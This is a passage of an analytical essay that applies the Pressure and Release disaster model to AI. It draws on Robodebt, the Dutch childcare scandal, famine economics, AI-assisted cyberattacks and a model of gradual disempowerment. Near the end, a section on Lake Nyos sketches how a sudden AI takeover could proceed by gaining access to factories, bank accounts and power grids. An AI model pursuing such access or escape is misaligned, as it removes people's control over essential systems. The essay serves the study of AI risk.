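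The anti-corruption body also considered it very likely that, with competent, independent legal advice, the scheme would have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all. This challenges the claim in *At Risk* that dealing only with the causes closest to a disaster is not enough, because one lawyer's opinion might have prevented this disaster while every root cause was still in place. But the demand for savings would have remained, and ministers could have asked Parliament to change the law. The Royal Commission thought such a change would have met parliamentary and public opposition, so it would at least have been argued over openly.

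### How people stopped it, and what could make such erosion last

Institutional erosion is the decline of an institution's ability to do its job, correct its errors and answer to the people it serves. Robodebt was an example of decline in all three. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. Instead, the scheme continued for almost three more years.

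In 2019, two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling on averaging. But it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September that averaged earnings alone could not prove a debt. The second case ended with a court declaration to the same effect. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts from averaged earnings alone. The inquiry began only in 2022, after voters had elected a new government, so it exposed how the scheme had worked but did not stop it.

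Correcting the scheme depended on conditions that automation had not yet removed. Outsiders could understand the mistake because the arithmetic was simple. Staff could still calculate a debt from payslips. Judges did not rely on the department's system, and enough written records survived for investigators to reconstruct who had known what.

More advanced AI could weaken each of these, although Robodebt gives no evidence that it will. Suppose a model estimated debts from hundreds of details about each person. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that experts could examine them, but publishing a large model might not show why it had calculated that a particular student owed money. If the appeals tribunal used the same model, it might repeat the mistake. And if nobody in the department could still work out a debt by hand, a court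 ruling that the system was unlawful would be hard to carry out, because officials would have no other way to run the service, especially if millions of people needed their benefits the following week.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that courts can fail to correct the harm around an automated system even when they don't use it themselves. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments from them, often over small paperwork mistakes. The authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The officials who checked these applications could not see why the model had picked them.

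For years, until October 2019, the highest Dutch court for such cases upheld the rule that parents who had made a mistake could have to repay the whole benefit. Here too, people eventually exposed the injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. Much of the harm came from the repayment rule, which officials could have applied without any model. The case therefore shows how AI can add to institutional harm, but not that it was the main cause.

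### The argument that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI will do lasting damage to institutions such as the courts, universities and the press, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their account, institutions stay useful because people inside them take on roles, question one another and change the rules while keeping the public's trust. They argue that AI undermines this by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from each other.

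For example, a new tax official might ask an experienced colleague why a rule exists. The newcomer learns something, and the colleague may realise that the rule no longer makes sense. If the newcomer asks an AI system instead, the answer may be correct, but the colleague loses a chance to notice that the rule should change. If this happens across an organisation for years, fewer people there could understand its rules well enough to improve them.

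Hartzog and Silbey's argument covers predictive and automated decision tools, and they expect harm even when AI works exactly as intended, according to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Robodebt fits part of this account, because the department steered recipients away from staff and so lost many of the conversations in which an officer might have noticed that someone had worked for only part of the year.

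But Robodebt also suggests a serious objection to Hartzog and Silbey's argument. The department's officials short-circuited a decision with simple arithmetic, despite correct advice from experts in another department. If institutions can fail this way without AI, Hartzog and Silbey need to show that AI makes such failures more common or harder to correct. Public trust in institutions has fallen year after year, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, so a decline seen today may have causes other than AI. A fair test would compare similar offices under similar pressure, some with AI and some without, and measure how quickly each found and corrected its mistakes.

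Perlman (2026), in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, calls the article's argument provocative but raises a methodological problem. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article highly but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind.

Hartzog and Silbey's closing warning is also conditional, despite the phrase "death sentence". As quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they predict that institutions will dissolve if no rules limit the spread of AI, which leaves open the possibility that good rules could prevent it. Australia already had a law requiring officials to use people's actual fortnightly earnings, but it protected recipients only once someone managed to enforce it.

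## When an AI capability becomes a catastrophe

Before Robodebt, Australian officials rarely averaged welfare recipients' incomes, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. The same calculation did great harm once the department made recipients prove what they had earned and removed the staff who checked the results. If AI is similar, whether a model causes a catastrophe depends on how much people rely on it and whether they could manage without it or reverse its decisions, as well as on its abilities.

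### What the hazard is when nothing strikes

Unlike an earthquake, a gradual loss of control might not happen on a particular date, which makes it harder to say what the hazard is. One candidate is the AI capability itself, which Chin usually chose. But for the environmental harm from AI, he chose energy-intensive data centres, and noted that no single event triggers the harm.

The other candidate for the hazard is the capability in use, meaning AI doing the work and making the decisions that used to give people influence. This fits gradual disempowerment better, because a model that could do a tax inspector's job for a dollar a day takes away nobody's influence while it sits unused in a laboratory. The people exposed are those whose influence depends on that work. The trigger is a threshold after which they can no longer take the decisions back, and they might pass it without noticing. All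 of this is an inference from the Pressure and Release model's definitions.

Famine is the closest precedent. Wisner and colleagues attribute 86.9% of twentieth-century hazard deaths to famine and drought, a share that seems to rest on their own estimate of 70 million deaths. Official data give about 18 million, which would make the share about 63%. They raised the figure because governments often hide famines and officials sometimes count only deaths in feeding or refugee camps. For more than 20 years, China denied the famine of 1958–1961, which killed an estimated 13 million to 30 million people or more. A loss of influence leaves no bodies to count, so a government could deny it more easily than it could deny deaths on that scale.

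The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve without a collapse in the food supply. About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. By Sen's calculation, the province had only about 5% less food that year than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending and panic buying had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers. Labourers, fishermen and craftsmen starved because they could no longer buy enough food with what they earned.

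Suppose a labourer earns 10 a week and rice costs 1 a kilo, so a week's wage buys 10 kilos. If the wage rises to 15 but the price rises to 4, a week's wage buys only 3.75 kilos, even though the harvest has not changed. A sharecropper in the same village who is paid in rice loses nothing.

Critics have disputed Sen's harvest figures, partly because a fungal disease damaged the rice crop in late 1942, so the shortage may have been worse than Sen thought. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why some groups starved and others ate. Many workers in Calcutta's war industries received subsidised rice because the authorities wanted to keep production going, which fits the idea that institutions look after the people they need.

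An economy run by AI might likewise produce more than ever while people who work for a living lose their claim on what it produces. Citizens could also lose political influence if ministers no longer needed their taxes or labour. This comparison with the Bengal famine is an inference, and it is limited because Bengal's employers still needed labourers afterwards, so survivors could earn a living again. If AI did the work permanently, people could not recover in that way.

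### How catastrophe researchers took up vulnerability

Research on threats to humanity's survival used to concentrate on hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and hostile AI. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), first published in 2018, argued that this was too narrow, because a society can also collapse slowly or under a fairly small shock. The paper distinguishes hazards from vulnerabilities ("a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die") and expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

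They sorted vulnerabilities by how they come about. The examples in the last column of this table are inferences.

| Type | Why it exists | Example from Liu and colleagues | Possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | We need food, water and air | We read far more slowly than machines |
| Passive | Nobody acted | There is no defence against asteroids | A hospital never practises working without its AI |
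| Active | People acted without enough care | Computer chips used everywhere have security flaws | A bank dismisses the staff who could check its lending model |
| Intentional | Someone keeps it for a purpose | Spy agencies keep software flaws secret so they can exploit them | A supplier makes it hard for customers to leave |

The middle two types correspond to the legal ideas of omission and negligence, and the distinctions affect which remedies would work. Training might fix the hospital's problem, but it would not persuade the supplier to let its customers go. Liu and colleagues also worry that governments could use a simple technical fix, such as funding AI safety research, as an excuse to do nothing more, though they accept that such research may be indispensable.

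*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, reports a survey of experts on which of 302 known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. It lists the ten hazards with the most agreement across 254 responses, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, infrastructure disruption and harmful algal blooms. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. Opinion was split on flash floods, with 38 people thinking they could escalate and 39 disagreeing.

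AI was not among the 302 hazards, but the briefing added it and climate change after respondents pointed out that both were missing. The survey therefore shows that experts were worried about AI, but not how they would have ranked it against pandemics or war. Stauffer and colleagues also kept any hazard with at least five responses, so as few as five people could have produced a high level of agreement.

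*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) adds two ideas, amplification and latent risk, to hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a container ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk comes from present conditions but becomes active only in certain future circumstances. An office whose staff have forgotten how to work by hand would have a latent risk, since it may run well until an outage.

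Arnscheidt and colleagues think three trends have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections between countries, less diversity, and reliance on technology that no individual fully understands. They illustrate the first with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. A hundred hospitals that shared one AI model might be in the same position. Arnscheidt and colleagues also point out that greater complexity is often irreversible, because people lose the knowledge and equipment behind older methods.

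They believe AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before it matches people at most tasks, for example by destabilising economies and societies, but they do not estimate how likely this is. Their framework helps researchers decide what to look for, though they say it is not a complete causal model.

Both works use the death of 10% of the world's population as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. A peaceful and comfortable loss of influence would not meet that threshold. The 2023 briefing could still count such a loss, because its definition also covers a change in humanity's future course, provided that recovery is possible.

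### Cyberattacks and cryptography in late 2026

If the harm from AI depended only on its capability, careful organisations would suffer about as much as careless ones. Two cases from late 2026 offer some evidence on whether they do.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' AI agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left organisations that neglected basic security with less room for error. The agency thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted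 hacks*).

NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. In the Pressure and Release model, the neglected software is an unsafe condition and the pressure to save money on technology is a dynamic pressure that produces it, though this classification is an inference.

The case supports the idea that social conditions matter, but the agency's judgement is not a controlled comparison. A better test would compare how often attackers broke into well-defended and badly defended organisations of similar size and value. Good practice also depends on what attackers can do. If an AI agent can exploit a newly announced flaw within an hour, a company that installs updates every month is no longer careful enough. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published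 in December, warned more broadly that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

The second case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed", because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, kept their methods secret, and did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

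The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics. An organisation that has fully moved to those standards is therefore much less vulnerable than one that has not, even though both face the same AI capability. Researchers developed the standards mainly to guard against future quantum computers, so preparing for one hazard happened to protect people from another.

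Few organisations are likely to be well placed to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight large technology companies signed, urges everyone to move as soon as possible. A small clinic can't do this alone because it depends on its software suppliers. Moving also doesn't protect old messages that someone has already copied and could decrypt later.

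This protection exists only because there was a safe alternative. If AI found a practical way to break both the old and the new standards, careful and careless organisations would be equally exposed until mathematicians found a secure replacement. Social conditions can greatly affect how much harm a capability does, but only while people have some defence against it.

### Two societies with the same chance of failure

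An example with invented numbers shows how large that difference could be. Two societies use AI for some essential decisions, such as how to allocate hospital beds or run the power grid. In each society, the AI systems have a 10% chance of failing badly every year.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 10% | 10% |
| Essential decisions it has automated | 20% | 80% |
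| Automated decisions it could not recover after a failure | 10% | 80% |
| Expected loss | 0.002 | 0.064 |

For Society A, the expected loss is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002,

or 0.2% of all essential decisions in a year. For Society B it is 6.4%, which is 32 times as much, with AI that is just as reliable. To get its expected loss down to Society A's level by improving the technology alone, Society B would need systems that failed in only about 0.3% of years.

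Multiplying makes sense here because the numbers are probabilities and proportions, unlike experts' scores from 0 to 5. But the calculation assumes that a failure affects every automated decision at once, and it covers only one year. Adding up Society B's expected losses over 20 years would give 128% of its decisions, which is impossible because the society can permanently lose each decision only once.

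A further assumption is that dependence has no effect on the chance of failure. It might well have one. A society that automates more connects more systems to each other, gives attackers more reason to strike, and keeps fewer staff who would catch small faults. Suppose the yearly chance of failure is

5% + 25% × the share of decisions automated.

Society A's chance of failure is still 10%, but Society B's rises to 25%, which raises its expected loss from 0.064 to 0.16. The three factors are no longer separate, so nobody can say how much of the loss comes from the hazard and how much from society. Cutting back on automation also helps more. If Society B automated 40% of its decisions instead of 80%, its expected loss would fall by half under the first calculation, but by 70% under the second, from 0.16 to 0.048, because failures would also become rarer.

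Dependence on AI could also make failures less likely, because a society that uses AI everywhere may get better at running it. But even if Society B's yearly chance of failure fell to 2%, its expected loss would still be more than six times Society A's.

The formula almost completely misses gradual disempowerment. If nothing ever failed, it would give both societies an expected loss of zero. But if Society B could not take back its automated decisions, its citizens would have no control over 64% of its essential decisions, compared with 2% in Society A. For a gradual loss of control, the share of decisions that citizens cannot control matters more than the chance of a breakdown.

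### A model of policy myopia

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to model how a society could drift from the first situation to the second. Policy myopia means dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo imagines a time around 2049, after artificial general intelligence has arrived, when AI systems select the information governments see and favour whatever gets attention. Officials rush from one crisis to the next and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. Eventually too few people are left who could challenge the AI's recommendations, and the values built into the systems stay fixed while people's values change.

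In slightly simplified notation, the central equation is

*C*(next year) = *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *U*),

where *C* is people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, *D* is the share of decisions they have handed over, and *U* is 1 if they leave that capacity unused and 0 if they use it. If people hand over half their decisions but keep practising, they lose 4% of their capacity a year and half of it in about 17 years. If they hand over everything and never practise, they lose 17% a year and half of it in less than four years. As capacity falls, governments hand over more, which speeds up the fall.

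Sahoo argues that once capacity falls below some threshold, a government would never find it worthwhile to rebuild what was lost, because rebuilding would compete for money with AI systems that already work well. The table shows when society crosses that threshold under different assumptions.

| Yearly loss from handing over all decisions | Yearly loss from disuse | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
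| 3% | 2% | 40–50 years |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 years |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 years |

Sahoo takes this as evidence that the threshold exists whatever the rates are. But the result follows from the equation having no term for training new people or relearning old skills. Without one, capacity can only stay the same or fall, and if it keeps falling by at least a fixed percentage, it will eventually cross any threshold above zero. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce a recovery.

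Suppose we add a term for training that restores 17% of people's lost capacity each year. Even if people handed over everything and never practised, their capacity would then settle at half its original level instead of falling towards zero. Whether that is enough depends on where the threshold is. The Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI in colonoscopies performed about as well as they had before, which is some evidence that skills do come back.

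The rates are also uncertain. Sahoo bases the 8% mainly on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and people working with AI, and the 9% on studies of forgetting. None of these studies measured a government handing its decisions to advanced AI. Sahoo also converts monthly losses to yearly ones inconsistently. In one passage, skill losses of 5–20% a month become 8–12% a year, while in another, losses of 10–20% a month become 60–95% a year. Compounding 10–20% a month gives about 72–93% a year. If institutions forgot that fast, the threshold would be a year or two away, so the 9% is better read as an assumption than a measurement.

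Sahoo checks the argument against the US federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. This fits the idea that emergencies crowd out prevention. But Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. In any case, advanced AI was not making these budget decisions, and a smaller budget doesn't prove that officials had become less able to challenge anyone.

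Sahoo acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including the uncertain rates and the reliance on one country. The model is still useful because it identifies things to measure. Researchers could already record how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. If both figures fell for years in offices that used AI heavily, but not in similar offices that used it less, that would support the argument much better than the simulation does.

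### Lake Nyos and a sudden takeover

None of these measurements would have helped the 1,700 people, rich and poor alike, whom gas from Lake Nyos killed in 1986. Wisner and colleagues describe the area as fertile farmland that people had settled long before. Survival depended largely on where people slept that night and very little on what they owned, so in the model's terms, the deaths were due almost entirely to exposure rather than vulnerability.

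Liu and colleagues allow that for a few extreme hazards, vulnerability and exposure matter little, and people can only deal with the hazard itself. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Engineers also acted on the hazard at Lake Nyos, where in 2001 they installed a pipe that lets the gas escape gradually so that it can't build up and burst out again.

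A sudden AI takeover might look similar once it had begun. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divide hazard × exposure × vulnerability by people's ability to cope, and suggest that this ability "may be zero" after people lose control of a powerful AI. Dividing by a number close to zero makes the risk enormous, even if the other factors are small. The formula is only notional, but this result makes sense if good institutions could no longer protect anyone. Unlike in Guatemala, investigators would then have no unequal pattern of deaths to learn from.

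The gas collected under Lake Nyos without human help, whereas people would have to build an AI system and give it computing power, and probably access to other machines, before it could take over. Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the president could do little once the armed forces turned against him. But the armed forces already had the weapons and organisation to take over. An AI system in Society B would start in a similar position, with machines already making 80% of essential decisions. In Society A, it would first have to gain much more access, giving people more chances to notice and stop it.

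How closely a takeover would resemble Lake Nyos therefore depends on how much help the AI would need. If a system could go from a single laboratory to controlling the world in a few days, using only what it could invent or steal, the organisation of the rest of society would hardly matter, and the important decisions would be about whether to build it. Chin therefore places the main safeguards for this scenario at the development stage, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. If the system instead needed months of access to factories, bank accounts and power grids, much would depend on who had connected those systems to AI, what pressures had led them to do so, and whether anyone could still disconnect them.

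## Whether the model explains disasters or only sorts their causes

If an AI system gained control of a power grid, investigators could ask who had connected it and what pressures those people had been under. The answers would explain the disaster only if the pressures had made a difference. Wisner and colleagues call the Pressure and Release model both "an organising framework" and a "chain of causation". A framework can sort causes without showing that any of them mattered, but calling the model a chain of causation implies that they did, which could be wrong. Critics have raised several objections to the chain, some of which apply more strongly to AI than to floods.

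### When society also creates the hazard

The model's diagram puts society on the left and the hazard on the right. Andreas Malm, a human ecologist, argues in *The dialectics of disaster* that this division depended on a stable climate. In the 1970s, the founders of the approach saw that disasters were becoming more common, assumed that storms and droughts were as likely as ever, and concluded that people had become more vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues make a similar argument about later decades, but only on the condition that the number of hazards has not grown. Global warming undermines the assumption because society is now making many hazards worse.

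Malm's example is Khuzestan, an Iranian province that holds 80% of the National Iranian Oil Company's oil reserves. The company's products have contributed to global warming, and the province is suffering from the heat, which reached 54°C in its capital, Ahvaz, in 2017. In the summer of 2021, after rainfall in south-western Iran had dropped to 15% of the average, rivers dried up and security forces killed at least eight people during protests over water. The company had also drained a large wetland, Hour al-Azim, to look for more oil. The wetland had been a natural barrier against dust storms, and draining it made it a source of dust. In Malm's revised diagram, similar social forces press on both handles of the nutcracker.

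The example is stronger on the wetland than on the warming. Draining the wetland harmed nearby towns directly, but the warming comes from emissions all over the world, so most of the heat would have reached Khuzestan even if its oil had stayed in the ground. Malm also accepts that dams and large farming businesses contributed to the water shortage. The case shows that one industry can increase both a hazard and people's vulnerability to it, but not how much of the suffering came from each.

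*At Risk* had already conceded the main point in a passage that Malm quotes, which holds human action responsible for both the vulnerability and the greater hazard in the case of climate change. Malm still objects that the book also lists global warming among the dynamic pressures, when it belongs on the other side of the diagram as a source of hazards. Van Riet (2021) has a deeper objection, that the line between nature and culture behind the two sides is untenable.

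With AI, a single company can increase both the hazard and the vulnerability, because it creates the capability and also uses discounts and sales campaigns to encourage ministries to depend on it. Suppose, for illustration, that risk were hazard times vulnerability, and that both rose in proportion to the company's revenue. If revenue doubled, the risk would quadruple. Someone might blame the whole increase on the ministries' carelessness after studying only the ministries, or on the technology after studying only the AI model.

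The founders' argument by elimination also fails for AI. They could blame vulnerability because they thought the hazard had stayed the same, but AI models improve every few months. If the harm from AI grew tenfold in a year, better models might account for all of it. To learn anything about vulnerability, a researcher would have to compare organisations that used the same model at the same time. This is possible because thousands of organisations often start using a new model within weeks of its release.

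### A chain with no way back

The chain leads only from root causes to disaster. A 2003 framework by the geographer B. L. Turner and colleagues treats society and its environment as a single system in which effects can run in both directions. For example, farmers who lose a harvest to drought might clear more land to make up for it, and the bare soil might then hold less water in the next drought.

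The 2003 framework leaves out root causes. Turner and Zhou, in *Reflections on a vulnerability framework for sustainability science* (2023), explain that including the environment had already made the analysis more complex, and that systems thinking drew attention to feedback instead. A researcher who wants to study both root causes and feedback therefore has to combine two models.

Wisner and colleagues have a partial answer in their Access model, which follows households from one disaster to the next. It covers feedback on people's vulnerability but says much less about feedback on the hazard, which matters a great deal for AI, because customers pay for the next model. An AI version of the loop, which is an inference, might look like this:

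1. An office hands some of its work to an AI system.
2. The supplier uses the income, and what it learns from the office's use, to build a better and cheaper system.
3. The office's staff get less practice, so they find it harder to check the system or do without it.
4. For both reasons, the office hands over more work, and the loop begins again.

A second loop works against the first. An obvious failure may lead the office to take work back from the AI, or a regulator to demand that staff keep practising. The stronger loop determines whether dependence levels off or keeps growing.

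Suppose an office hands over 10 tasks, and each task handed over later leads to *g* more. If *g* is below 1, the total is

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5, the office eventually hands over 20 tasks. If *g* is 0.9, it hands over 100, and if *g* is 1 or more, it stops only when it runs out of tasks. Two offices that start with the same root causes, pressures and unsafe conditions could therefore hand over very different numbers of tasks, and the chain alone would not show why.

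This also challenges the claim in *At Risk* that only action on the whole chain is enough. If a rule requiring staff to practise lowered *g* from 0.9 to 0.5, 80 of the 100 tasks would not be handed over, even though no root cause had changed. Root causes could still explain why *g* was so high, or why nobody had passed the rule. For instance, a market with one dominant supplier might make it harder for the office to take work back. The chain and the loop are compatible if root causes affect the loop's strength, but someone would have to show that they do.

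### The charge of circularity

Phil O'Keefe helped start this line of research in 1976 but later criticized it. In 1998, he and Neil Middleton argued that the two models in *At Risk* produced only a tautology. Wisner and colleagues quote their parody, in which "people are vulnerable because they are poor and lack resources", and the poor are vulnerable for the same reason.

Wisner and colleagues answered that poverty and vulnerability are different. Poverty is a relation between people, while vulnerability also involves the physical environment at a particular time. They added that the vicious circle from one disaster to the next is not a tautology. Researchers on economic development had documented it under names such as the "ratchet effect".

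The reply is right about the logic, because a vicious circle can fail to occur, while a tautology is true whatever happens. For example, a trader who loses her stall in a flood may be less vulnerable next time if a relief agency gives her a better one on higher ground. But the reply works only if researchers can identify vulnerable people before the flood. If they call people vulnerable because they drowned, the explanation is circular.

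The AI version of the chain is more open to this charge than the original, because its definitions of the unsafe condition and the disaster overlap. If people already can't contest or reverse what an AI system does, that condition could hardly fail to "cause" an irreversible loss of influence. In a flood, a weak wall and a death are clearly different things.

If dependence on AI and citizens' influence were measured separately, evidence could contradict the claim that dependence leads to a loss of influence. A ministry could test for dependence, the unsafe condition, by switching off its AI system for a day and seeing whether staff could still do essential work. Researchers could measure citizens' influence by checking, for example, whether the service changed as ordered after an election or a court ruling. A ministry might fail the first test but pass the second if another supplier could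 quickly rebuild the service under the new rules.

### How far back to go

Every root cause has causes, and analysts stop at different points. Sen's account of famine begins with what people own and what they can buy with it. Ribot (2022), in *Violent silence*, points out that Sen does not trace the history behind those assets. Someone who did trace it for the labourers of Bengal might go back through land law to colonial conquest, and then to the reasons for the conquest.

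Safety researchers have raised a similar problem about accidents. According to *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, causes are "relative rather than absolute", and people choose them after the event through a social or psychological process. *Engineering a Safer World* discusses a related issue with models that explain accidents as chains, which is that choosing the events and conditions involves subjectivity. Two honest investigators could therefore find different root causes for the same accident, depending on where each was satisfied with the explanation and stopped looking.

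One way to limit the regress is to compare two cases and stop at a difference between them that accounts for their different results. This rule is an inference and not part of *At Risk*. Suppose one hospital still trains enough radiologists and another has stopped. The invention of computers can't explain the difference, because both hospitals have computers, but a difference in their budgets might.

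By this rule, the right root cause depends on the question. The absence of an authority above states can't explain why one country's ministries depend on AI more than another's, since it applies equally to every country. It might help explain why the world has no enforceable limit on AI, if the comparison is with a world that has such an authority. But nobody can observe that world, so the claim is much harder to check.

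### Whether the chain fits any disaster

*Anthropology and Disaster* (Anderskov, 2004), a thesis at Aarhus University, applied the model to a 2001 flood in the Mutarara District of Mozambique. The district had been through colonial rule, a war of independence and a long civil war. The harm it identified was "virtually identical" to the harm that *At Risk* found in its analysis of the 1987 and 1988 floods in Bangladesh, even though the root causes and dynamic pressures were very different. Anderskov concluded that this casts doubt on the model's causal claims.

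The model explains disasters only to a limited degree. Different histories can produce the same weak houses on the same low ground. Floods also tend to destroy crops and homes and spread disease, so a list of such losses will look similar in most countries. A stronger test would be whether the model explains how many people died and which groups they belonged to.

Interconnected Risks' *Root causes* reports the reverse pattern, that many seemingly unrelated disasters have "surprisingly similar" root causes. One of its categories is a lack of awareness or preparation in how authorities govern risk. The similarity may be real, but it may also come from the breadth of the category, since investigators could probably find some lack of preparation after almost any disaster. "Competition" and "concentrated power" could be applied just as broadly in explanations of AI. If a ministry that kept its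 fallback had just as many competitors and suppliers as one that lost it, neither label would explain the loss.

Anderskov also objects that the model cannot account for how victims behave and therefore places all the blame on the authorities and on history. The Access model partly answers this objection because it describes households' choices. The objection still matters for AI. People often hand over decisions because they like the results, so an account that treated every user as a victim of competition would miss much of why dependence grows.

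### Attempts to test the links

Some statistics support the broad claim that society affects who dies in disasters. Wisner and colleagues cite Red Cross figures on 2,557 disasters between 1991 and 2000, grouped by the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income.

| Human development | Deaths per disaster | Economic loss per disaster |
|---|---|---|
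| Low | 1,052 | $79 million |
| Medium | 145 | $209 million |
| High | 23 | $636 million |

Two-thirds of the deaths occurred in the countries with low scores and 2% in those with high scores. A separate United Nations study examined more than 200 indicators and found that the same index was the best predictor of deaths. The index is not based on counts of disaster victims, so this evidence avoids most of the circularity.

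The table may still exaggerate the difference. The disasters in the three groups were not equally severe, and Wisner and colleagues note that events with only a few deaths often go unreported. If more of these events went unreported in poor countries, their average would look too high. The last column shows the opposite pattern, because richer countries have more property to lose. Similarly, a long AI outage might cost a rich country more money than a poor one, even if citizens of the poor country lost more say over how their government treated them.

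More importantly, the figures show that people in poorer countries die more often in disasters, but they don't show the steps in between, such as whether debt caused unsafe housing that then caused the deaths. In 2003, Wisner and colleagues themselves described "a serious lack of analysis of the linkages" between global processes and vulnerability.

Wisner and colleagues also set themselves a demanding standard by insisting that a correlation does not explain the process behind it. After Hurricane Andrew devastated much of Miami in 1992, domestic violence against women increased. They attribute this partly to anxiety among working-class men, many of whom feared for their jobs after companies cut staff and restructured. This is plausible, but to test it one would want to know whether violence rose more in neighbourhoods where more men had reason to fear losing their jobs.

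Researchers who cite the 2003 framework rarely do such tests. Turner and Zhou checked 157 case studies, from 147 papers that cited it, for 12 features. They had planned to include whether the researchers had tested the links between parts of the system. Almost none had, so Turner and Zhou instead used an easier question, whether the researchers had validated their measurements. This result concerns a neighbouring framework, so it can't show how often anyone has tested the Pressure and Release model. But it does suggest that researchers can cite a causal framework for years without testing the causal links it proposes.

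Measurement is part of the difficulty. Faas reports the criticism that vulnerability is often extremely complex to measure, and that a measure that works in one setting often fails in another. For AI, the number of people who can do a task by hand might be a good measure of vulnerability in a tax office but useless in a stock exchange, where no number of people could trade fast enough.

Prediction also requires knowing the hazard. Wisner and colleagues give the example of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which erupted in 1991 after lying dormant for 600 years. Before the eruption, someone surveying nearby villages might have had no reason to list the volcano as a danger. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 had also existed all along, but an inspector judging a bank's software a year earlier could not have taken them into account.

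### The hazards that the authors left out

*At Risk* excludes technological hazards "for the simple reason that they are not natural in origin". Wisner and colleagues wanted to correct explanations that blamed disasters on nature, so they saw little point in studying hazards that people had obviously created. They still call the assessment of vulnerability relevant to technological disasters, and they did not think the method failed for technology.

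In 1984, a chemical factory in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas. Poor people had settled densely around the plant for the same reasons that lead people elsewhere to build on steep slopes. Wisner and colleagues discuss the case only briefly and put it at the limits of their analysis, because it was chiefly a failure of a technical and social system. Their model can explain why so many people lived next to the factory, but it explains less about why the plant failed.

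This exclusion doesn't rule out applying the model to AI, but it removes the model's most striking result. Readers in 1994 might have been surprised by how far social conditions explained deaths in an earthquake. Readers already know that people make AI, so the model has to add something else, such as evidence that two ministries with the same AI system would suffer very different harm.

The book's closer precedent is the Green Revolution, which brought new varieties of grain to poor countries in the twentieth century. According to Wisner and colleagues, the new crops shifted the risk of drought and flood from "modern" farmers to people with little or no land. Poor families lost access to common land that had helped support them, and came to depend on farm wages that a flood could interrupt. The technology changed who was vulnerable and was not itself the hazard. AI may work in a similar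 way if it raises a company's output while making its staff easier to replace.

The model excludes nuclear war because people produce it directly, although it includes other wars as causes of disasters. The same reason would exclude the deliberate use of AI to kill. It applies less to gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to intend the final result.

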